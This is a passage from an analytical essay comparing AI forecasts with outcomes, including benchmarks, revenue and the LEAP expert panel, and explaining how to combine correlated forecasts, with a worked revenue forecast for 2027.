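The benchmark forecasts were good, and their ranges contained the result about as often as they should have. But the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by accident. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2 to 24 percent. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that the best score had already passed the pre-announcement median by the end of 2024, a year early. Epoch puts that median about 30 points too low and the post-announcement median about 10 points too high. The combined median was close to the result because it fell between the two.

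The forecasters may have been more accurate on SWE-bench Verified than the table suggests. Scores had stopped near 80 percent, and the faulty tests that OpenAI's audit found would probably have kept even a perfect programmer to about 84 percent, which is below the median forecast. Before the audit, Epoch was puzzled that scores had stopped rising and doubted that faulty problems were the cause.

Respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often said that the tasks looked hard, and did not extrapolate from past scores. Many also expected companies not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking. These respondents were partly forecasting what companies would publish.

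Revenue was the worst underestimate in the table. The starting value of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew by a factor of 4.8. The same people overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of three.

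The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance for computer security, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier penalties average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. Three questions can't show much about skill, but the results suggest that being good at predicting test scores doesn't make someone good at predicting the consequences.

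Epoch also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better on the five benchmarks (an average of +0.059, versus −0.014), but chance would produce a difference that large about 39 percent of the time. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions likewise had almost no connection to beliefs about long-run risk.

Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*, had a median date for AGI of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch, a crucial disagreement between them is over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards AGI. Two people who disagree about this could make identical forecasts for next year's scores, so checking those forecasts wouldn't show which of them was right about AGI.

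### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a larger and more varied exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which started in June 2025 and puts new questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, well-known economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, about three times as long as respondents to the AI Impacts survey.

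The experts expected faster progress than the public on most questions. Their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030 was 75 percent, compared with the public's 50 percent. They expected AI to assist in 18 percent of American work hours by then, while the public expected 10 percent. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they differed, the experts usually expected a little more progress.

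The pattern is less clear on these later questions. The ForecastBench dates come from Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, and the other dates come from the institute.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 92 GW | 86 GW | 83 GW |
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
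| AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 |

Superforecasters gave the earliest dates on the last two questions. They may have had an advantage on the ForecastBench question because they know more than most people about superforecasting. By July 2026 the institute thought AI had likely matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although Good Judgment disputes this.

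The panel also provides a rare comparison of insiders with outsiders. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. If working in industry gave people important private knowledge about the next few years, their forecasts would probably stand out. But not everyone in the industry group works at a leading AI company, and those who do may hesitate to reveal what they know. The comparison also doesn't measure how accurate each group's forecasts were.

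### The panel's forecasts against results

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, compared several of its forecasts with what had happened by October. Most of the results below come from him, and the time horizon comes from the institute.

| Question | Median forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
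| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard problems) | experts: 14% by the end of 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Work assisted by AI | most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The panel's FrontierMath forecast was off by years. It expected a score of 75 percent in 2030, but scores rose from 40 percent to 94 percent in nine months. Epoch AI found errors in 42 percent of the benchmark's problems and published a corrected version in June 2026, so early and late scores aren't strictly comparable, but a correction can't account for a rise that large.

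Two sources give different scores for AI on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, and gives this as the minimum at which the question for 2026 could resolve. Todd says that AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. The hard set then contained 15 problems, so 33 percent means five solved, and 53 percent would mean eight if Todd is using the same set. The figures could both be right if another system did better than GPT-5.2, or if Todd's figure comes from different problems, since the website changes them over time.

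On either figure, AI reached the experts' forecast for 2030 about five years early. But each problem is worth nearly seven points, so a little luck can change the score a lot. A reader of the institute's post noted that four earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. By this count, GPT-5.2 solved only two problems that earlier models had not.

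The panel's median forecast for time horizons was much closer, partly because it covered only eight months. The time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and METR announced 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before it closed. One more doubling by December would bring the time horizon to 6.2 hours, close to Todd's own forecast of 6. METR has since found that horizons for 50 percent success double every 3.6 months, so the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours will probably be far too low.

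Revenue again beat the forecasts. Another year of growth at the same rate would take it from $30.4 billion at the end of 2025 to about $144 billion at the end of 2026. The run rates reported for OpenAI and Anthropic by late September already total about $135 billion, so this crude calculation looks better than the superforecasters' $90 billion, though they may have answered before the full figures for 2025 were out. Even *AI 2027*, which most people considered extreme, had the largest AI company earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026.

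The forecast about AI at work also looks too low, but in this case the reason is that the panel was given too low a starting figure. Murphy and colleagues explain that the panel saw an estimate that AI had assisted in 2 percent of work hours in November 2024. The economists who produced it later revised it to between 1.6 and 6.6 percent, and the institute now uses the midpoint of 4.1. Panelists who expected 4 percent a year later were predicting that use would double. If 4.1 and 5.7 percent are comparable, use rose by about 40 percent, so these panelists expected faster growth than there was.

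### When the panel expects general AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about artificial general intelligence. To qualify, a system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine out of ten colleagues) on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The question resolves when more than half of the panelists agree that such a system exists.

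The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that this will happen before 2100. If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also give 80 percent, and their median date is 2047.

These dates assume that AGI will happen, so they make it sound nearer than the full forecasts imply. An 80 percent chance that it happens at all, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. By the same arithmetic, the chance doesn't reach 50 percent until the late 2050s. Combining medians this way is only approximate, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" is clearly too strong a summary.

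The date is also hard to reconcile with the AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2042. HLMI includes physical work and has to cost less than human workers, so it should come later than the panel's AGI. The two surveys asked different people, and the panel's date has to allow time for a majority to agree. Neither difference seems enough to explain why the harder milestone has the earlier date, so question wording may again have had a large effect.

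Asking panelists to predict other panelists' answers also makes the results easy to misreport. An expert who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will describe progress as "rapid" hasn't given rapid progress a 23 percent chance. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its account of an earlier question of this kind after readers pointed out an error in the framing.

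The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals change their minds. The institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters started lower and rose about twice as much, as one would hope from people who had been too cautious.

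### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

He also scores his own five formal forecasts. Three results were within his range or still on course for it, and two were well above it. For example, he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had already reached 40 percent a year earlier. He also gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by December 2027. OpenAI has since claimed a solution to one, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

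The ranking's obvious weakness is that it covers a single period of fast progress. A group that always expects rapid change will look good in such a period whether or not it knows anything, but it would have done badly in the years when self-driving cars kept failing to arrive. Todd, describing his own mistakes, says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old rate and the new one. That was reasonable, and if progress had slowed again, he would have been too optimistic.

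Over a longer period, the experts' forecasts did not consistently err in one direction. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander checked AI researchers' 2016 predictions of milestones against what had happened by 2023. The researchers had expected six milestones too early and six too late, and only one result fell outside their 90 percent range. Alexander later qualifies his praise of the forecasts, but a group that predicts progress too slowly in one period may not do so in the next.

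The successes and failures are also correlated. If two equally good groups answer five unrelated questions, the chance that a given group is closer on all five is 1 in 32, but it rises to 1 in 2 if all five answers depend only on how quickly the same few models improve. The questions about FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue are not quite that closely linked, but together they are much closer to one independent test than to four.

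Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after he knew many of the results. The panel has also answered questions about robotics, drug discovery and hiring, and most of its long-range forecasts won't resolve for years. Todd also has a stake in the conclusion. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and evidence that people were too cautious supports that argument. But he reports his own misses and gives figures that readers can look up.

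Company leaders are the hardest to rank, because they make predictions in essays and interviews, often without a probability or a clear test. The panelists had to give numbers, so their errors can be measured. For example, a forecast of 75 percent for FrontierMath can turn out to be 19 points off.

Todd's rule allows a rough comparison. If a leader says six months and the prediction takes up to 18 to come true, the forecast was too early by a factor of up to three. If the panel made its FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and meant the end of 2030, it expected reaching 75 percent to take 64 months. It took at most 13, so the panel's forecast was too late by a factor of about five. On that question, the leaders' approach would have been more accurate even after a generous allowance for lateness. But FrontierMath was one of the panel's worst misses, and the rule was fitted to leaders' statements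 after the fact.

The rule is little help with the predictions that matter most. Murphy and colleagues report that prominent company leaders expect human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of those dates haven't passed. In March 2025, Klein's sources expected AGI in two or three years. Multiplying that by one to three gives a date between 2027 and 2034, and nobody knows whether a factor that worked for months also works for years.

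The evidence for how the other groups rank is uneven. Experts underestimated progress on FrontierMath, and the public underestimated it more. The evidence that superforecasters do worse than experts comes mostly from earlier contests, and across all the questions in the 2022 tournament, the gap between the best and worst groups could have been luck. On the panel, superforecasters have been close to the experts, and in 2026 they were sometimes faster.

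Ranking whole groups also hides large differences within them. Disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each person's uncertainty accounts for the rest. The median expert expected 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro in 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60 percent. Anyone seeking good advice would do better to find out who those superforecasters were than to avoid the whole group. The institute has said it wants to identify the most accurate panelists and see what else they believe.

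### Where slower expectations held

Forecasts of little change in the wider economy have been much more accurate so far. Todd, like most forecasters, expected that AI would not have had large effects on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't.

Forecasters deserve only modest credit for predicting no large change in GDP by next year, since that prediction is nearly always right. But some well-known people had forecast the opposite. Tom's Guide's *Even the people building AI don't know exactly where it's going* recalls that Amodei suggested AI would cause massive unemployment, and reports that Altman recently admitted he may have overestimated how quickly AI would eliminate entry-level office jobs. Ranking forecasters on their predictions about jobs rather than benchmarks might well put company leaders last.

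Both results should be interpreted with caution. Murphy and colleagues cite the economist Jason Furman's estimate that the AI boom accounted for roughly half of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. That growth came largely from spending on equipment and software, so it reflects what companies expect from AI more than what AI has done for other businesses. A forecaster who counts building data centres as an effect of AI could argue that AI's effect on GDP is already large.

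In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported no widespread displacement, but they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. People with up to a year's experience made up 15 percent of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies in 2023 and 7 percent when the panel answered in late 2025. The panel's median expert expects the share to be only slightly higher in 2040, at 7.8 percent. Some panelists blamed AI for the low share and others blamed the wider economy.

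Revenue doesn't fit neatly into either kind of result. Customers paid far more for AI than almost anyone had predicted, which is hard to explain if the models are only good at passing tests. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate of $135 billion is less than half a percent of an American economy of roughly $30 trillion, even if every customer were American. Revenue could double again without a noticeable effect on GDP, so the same people may have been too cautious about sales and right to be cautious about economic growth.

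## Combining forecasts that share their sources

If investors, company staff, surveyed researchers and tournament forecasters all expect fast AI progress, how confident a forecaster should be depends on where each group got its opinion. Investors talk to company staff, who in turn notice how much investors are spending. All four groups look at the same few benchmark charts, so if one of those charts is misleading, they can all be wrong together.

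### One set of measurements, several forecasts

The forecast behind *AI 2027* relied on the time horizons METR had published a month earlier. In early 2026 the RAND review by Sarma and colleagues cited both the forecast and the time horizons for the claim that AI agents could carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s if horizons kept doubling every seven months, or by late 2026 or early 2027 at the faster recent rate. Sarma and colleagues also thank Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, for feedback.

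All three sources for the arrival of week-long tasks depend on one set of measurements, so they are not independent. The faster prediction turned out well, since METR reported week-long tasks in November 2026. But METR also made the measurements behind the prediction, so a flaw in its choice of tasks could affect both the forecast and its apparent confirmation.

Some benchmarks also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. According to Sarma and colleagues, this became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance, and the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about it.

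The review describes the same difficulty with money. The firms that invest the most often make the boldest predictions, so their forecasts and spending reinforce each other "rather than serve as independent confirmation". It also warns that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives. Yet it calls surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power independent methods, and therefore treats their agreement as stronger evidence. The warnings are more convincing than the claim of independence, because people who answer surveys can look up Metaculus forecasts, and Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys. The review is itself linked to the companies it discusses, since AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft, which the human researchers then checked and revised.

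A widely shared forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Gordon Moore called his law about computer chips "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every chip maker knew it would fall behind if it didn't match the pace the law predicted. If AI companies order chips because they expect a trend to continue, those orders may be part of the reason it does.

### How many sources there really are

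Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler are known for this result, which appears in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Each person's error can be split into a part that everyone shares, perhaps from a misleading chart, and a part that is theirs alone. A ρ of 0.6 means that the shared part accounts for 60 percent of the variance. Asking more people reduces only the individual part of the combined forecast's error.

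Ten insiders with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent ones.

| People asked | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |

However many people a forecaster asks, their combined answers are worth no more than those of 1/ρ independent people, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth at least as much as any number of people whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. So a forecaster who has already talked to two engineers at OpenAI will usually learn more from one of its customers than from a third engineer. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) describe how surprisingly little another correlated expert usually adds in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*.

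A correlation of 0.6 between forecasters' errors is realistic. *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)* (Diebold, Mora and Shin, 2025) uses a quarterly survey of American economic forecasters that began in 1968, and estimates correlations of 0.58 to 0.65 for errors about inflation and 0.80 to 0.84 for errors about economic growth. In the shortest-range inflation forecasts, averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the squared error by 34 percent compared with a typical individual's, and averaging fifteen reduced it by 39 percent. The errors of people who forecast AI from the same handful of charts could easily be as closely correlated.

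In the formula, ρ is the correlation between people's errors, not how often they agree. Ten accurate clocks show nearly the same time even if their small errors are unrelated. Nobody can yet measure the errors in forecasts about 2030, so the forecaster has to estimate ρ from how each person formed her view.

Dependence makes an even bigger difference when a forecaster updates a probability after hearing from each insider. Suppose she gives a claim a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An insider then tells her that it is true, and she thinks insiders are twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by this likelihood ratio of 2, giving 2 to 4, or 33 percent. Ten independent insiders saying the same would multiply the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024, and raise the probability to over 99 percent. If the ten count as only 1.56 independent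 ones, they multiply the odds by 2^1.56, or about 2.95, and raise the probability to 42 percent, only nine percentage points more than the first insider alone.

That calculation assumes that each insider's impression is a normally distributed signal, equally accurate for all insiders, and that every pair of signals is equally correlated. In reality, some pairs may be more correlated than others, for example if five insiders work at one company and five at another. Diebold and colleagues show that the average correlation is still enough to work out the accuracy of a simple average, provided the errors are of similar size. Applying Bayes' rule would require more detail than the average correlation. If nine insiders are repeating what the tenth saw for himself, the forecaster needs to hear only from the tenth.

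A forecaster can also ask people what they have seen instead of what they conclude. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. Suppose each of ten insiders has seen ten equally informative test results, six shared by all of them and four known only to that insider. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.6, and the average of the ten is about as accurate as an estimate based on 16 different results. But together the insiders have seen 46 different results, and a forecaster who collected those results instead of the estimates could use them all.

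### Simple averages and track records

In 1969 Bates and Granger published a method for weighting forecasts so that their combination is as accurate as possible. It gives more weight to forecasters who make smaller errors and whose errors differ from other people's. Yet Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than fifty years of research in *Forecast combinations* and concluded that the plain average is hard to beat. In the M4 forecasting competition, for example, an equally weighted combination came third on yearly data, ahead of many far more complicated methods.

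Forecasters don't know the best weights in advance, so they have to estimate them from past errors. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes evidence that these estimates are often further from the best weights than equal weights are.

Suppose Dana's errors have a variance of 1, Evan's have a variance of 1.5, and the two are uncorrelated. The best combination gives Dana 60 percent of the weight and has an error variance of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, which is only 4 percent higher. But if Evan happened to do better on the few questions in the record, and the forecaster gave him the 60 percent, the variance would be 0.70. Unequal weights could therefore reduce her accuracy by more than they could improve it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds more generally that two sets of weights must differ surprisingly widely before the difference in accuracy is meaningful.

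Weighting helps when some people are much worse than others. If Evan's variance were 9, the equal average would have a variance of 2.5, which is worse than Dana's 1. The best weights, with 90 percent for Dana, would give 0.90. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* found that averages improved most when they included only the experts who did particularly well individually, though those experts were estimating correlations rather than predicting events.

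A track record must also be long enough to show that the gap is real, and must cover similar questions. Sarma and colleagues cite evidence that weighting by past accuracy can substantially improve forecasts, but they consider its use for long-range questions an open problem. If someone has predicted benchmark scores well for several years, it is reasonable to give extra weight to their forecast of next year's scores, but nobody has a comparable record on the arrival of AGI.

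Averaging doesn't help much when everyone uses the same information and similar methods, as Wang and colleagues point out. It can also produce a date that nobody's reasoning supports. Some experts think larger versions of current systems will reach AGI by the early 2030s, while others think AGI needs a different approach that may not arrive until after 2050. If one theory implies 2030 and the other 2060, the average is 2045, which would surprise both sides. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking at the theories behind the dates before averaging them. A forecast that gives each theory a probability shows the disagreement.

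### A forecast for the end of 2027

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the combined run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic report for December 2027 will exceed $400 billion.

She starts with the trend. If the combined run rate grew as fast as the leading developers' did in 2025, by a factor of 4.8 a year, it would rise from about $135 billion in late September 2026 to about $960 billion fifteen months later. If she trusted the trend completely, she would be almost certain that the run rate would pass $400 billion.

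To allow for a slowdown, she divides her probability among four growth rates. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method.

| Growth per year | Run rate at end of 2027 | Allowing for a change of trend | Adding committed spending | Adding the insider's fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×4.8 | $960bn | 20% | 10% | 7% |
| ×3 | $530bn | 35% | 45% | 31% |
| ×2 | $320bn | 30% | 35% | 48% |
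| ×1.3 | $190bn | 15% | 10% | 14% |
| **Chance of more than $400bn** | | **55%** | **55%** | **38%** |

Next she considers committed spending, because the companies can't sell more AI than they have the computing power to run. Large companies bought perhaps 2.6 times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic's capacity grows by the same factor and each unit earns as much as now, their run rate will reach about $450 billion. To reach $960 billion, they would have to earn more than twice as much from each unit, so she halves the probability of the fastest growth. She also lowers the probability of the slowest, because Microsoft and others are still short of capacity. The two changes happen to cancel out, so the chance of passing $400 billion stays at 55 percent, but the range is narrower.

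She doesn't count the spending as separate evidence of fast growth, because the companies signed their contracts partly because they had seen the same rising revenue. The contracts help her forecast supply but add little to her forecast of demand.

Then an employee at one of the companies tells her that many large customers are cutting back when their first contracts expire. She thinks she would be twice as likely to hear this if the run rate ended up below $400 billion as if it ended up above that. This halves the odds and lowers her probability to 38 percent. If a colleague of his says the same, both have probably seen the same sales report. With a correlation of 0.6, they count as 1.25 independent sources, so the probability falls to 34 percent. If she treated them as fully independent, it would fall to 23 percent.

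Before she puts the forecast away, she writes down what would show that each step was wrong:

- **The starting figure.** It depends on unnamed sources. If the lower report of OpenAI's revenue from August was closer to the truth, the starting figure is about $105 billion, and even tripling every year would only just pass $400 billion.
- **The change of trend.** If the combined run rate is near $300 billion by the end of March 2027, growth hasn't slowed and she allowed too much for a slowdown.
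- **Committed spending.** If revenue keeps growing much faster than computing power, supply was less of a limit than she thought. If big data centres open late, it was more of one.
- **The insider's fact.** If large customers say in mid-2027 that they have renewed their contracts at the same size or larger, the employee was wrong or had seen an unusual group.

She also keeps her probability from each stage so that she can score each one separately. If the run rate ends below $400 billion, her Brier penalty is 0.30 without the insider's fact and 0.14 with it. If it ends above, the penalties are 0.20 and 0.38. She will need a few dozen questions to know whether talking to insiders makes her forecasts better.

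### Who chooses the questions

Some forecasters would have insiders and investors suggest which questions matter, but leave the probabilities entirely to tournament forecasters or statistical models. For example, an engineer might mention that her managers now care most about how long an AI agent can work before a person has to step in. A question writer could turn this into a precise question, and people who have never met the engineer would forecast the answer. Her knowledge of what matters would be useful even if her own predictions were too optimistic.

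Sarma and colleagues expect a looser division of labour, similar to quantitative finance, if AGI may be only months or a few years away. Several statistical models would take in frequent data on spending, benchmarks and hiring, and human analysts would adjust the results using their knowledge of the situation. Sarma and colleagues consider AI companies best placed to run such models, because they have the most informative data on how much AI contributes to their research. But they also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. To reconcile these two positions, the companies would have to let outsiders check their models and score the forecasts.

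Critics can object that this arrangement only moves the insiders' bias into the choice of questions. Suppose insiders propose eight questions about coding and mathematics and two about whether ordinary businesses will change how they work. Forecasters give an 80 percent chance of rapid progress on each of the eight and 20 percent on each of the two. The average is 68 percent, which sounds like a forecast of rapid change. With five questions of each kind and the same probabilities, the average would be 50 percent. Scoring the forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because all ten could be well calibrated.

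The objection is right about the overall impression a set of questions gives, but question writers can partly answer it by asking outsiders for suggestions too. Sarma and colleagues want econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology to join in AI forecasting. An economist might ask about productivity in hospitals, and a sceptic might ask which of this year's pilot schemes will still be running in two years. Insiders would still influence the list, but anyone could read it and see what was missing, which is much harder with an insider's private impression of where AI is going.
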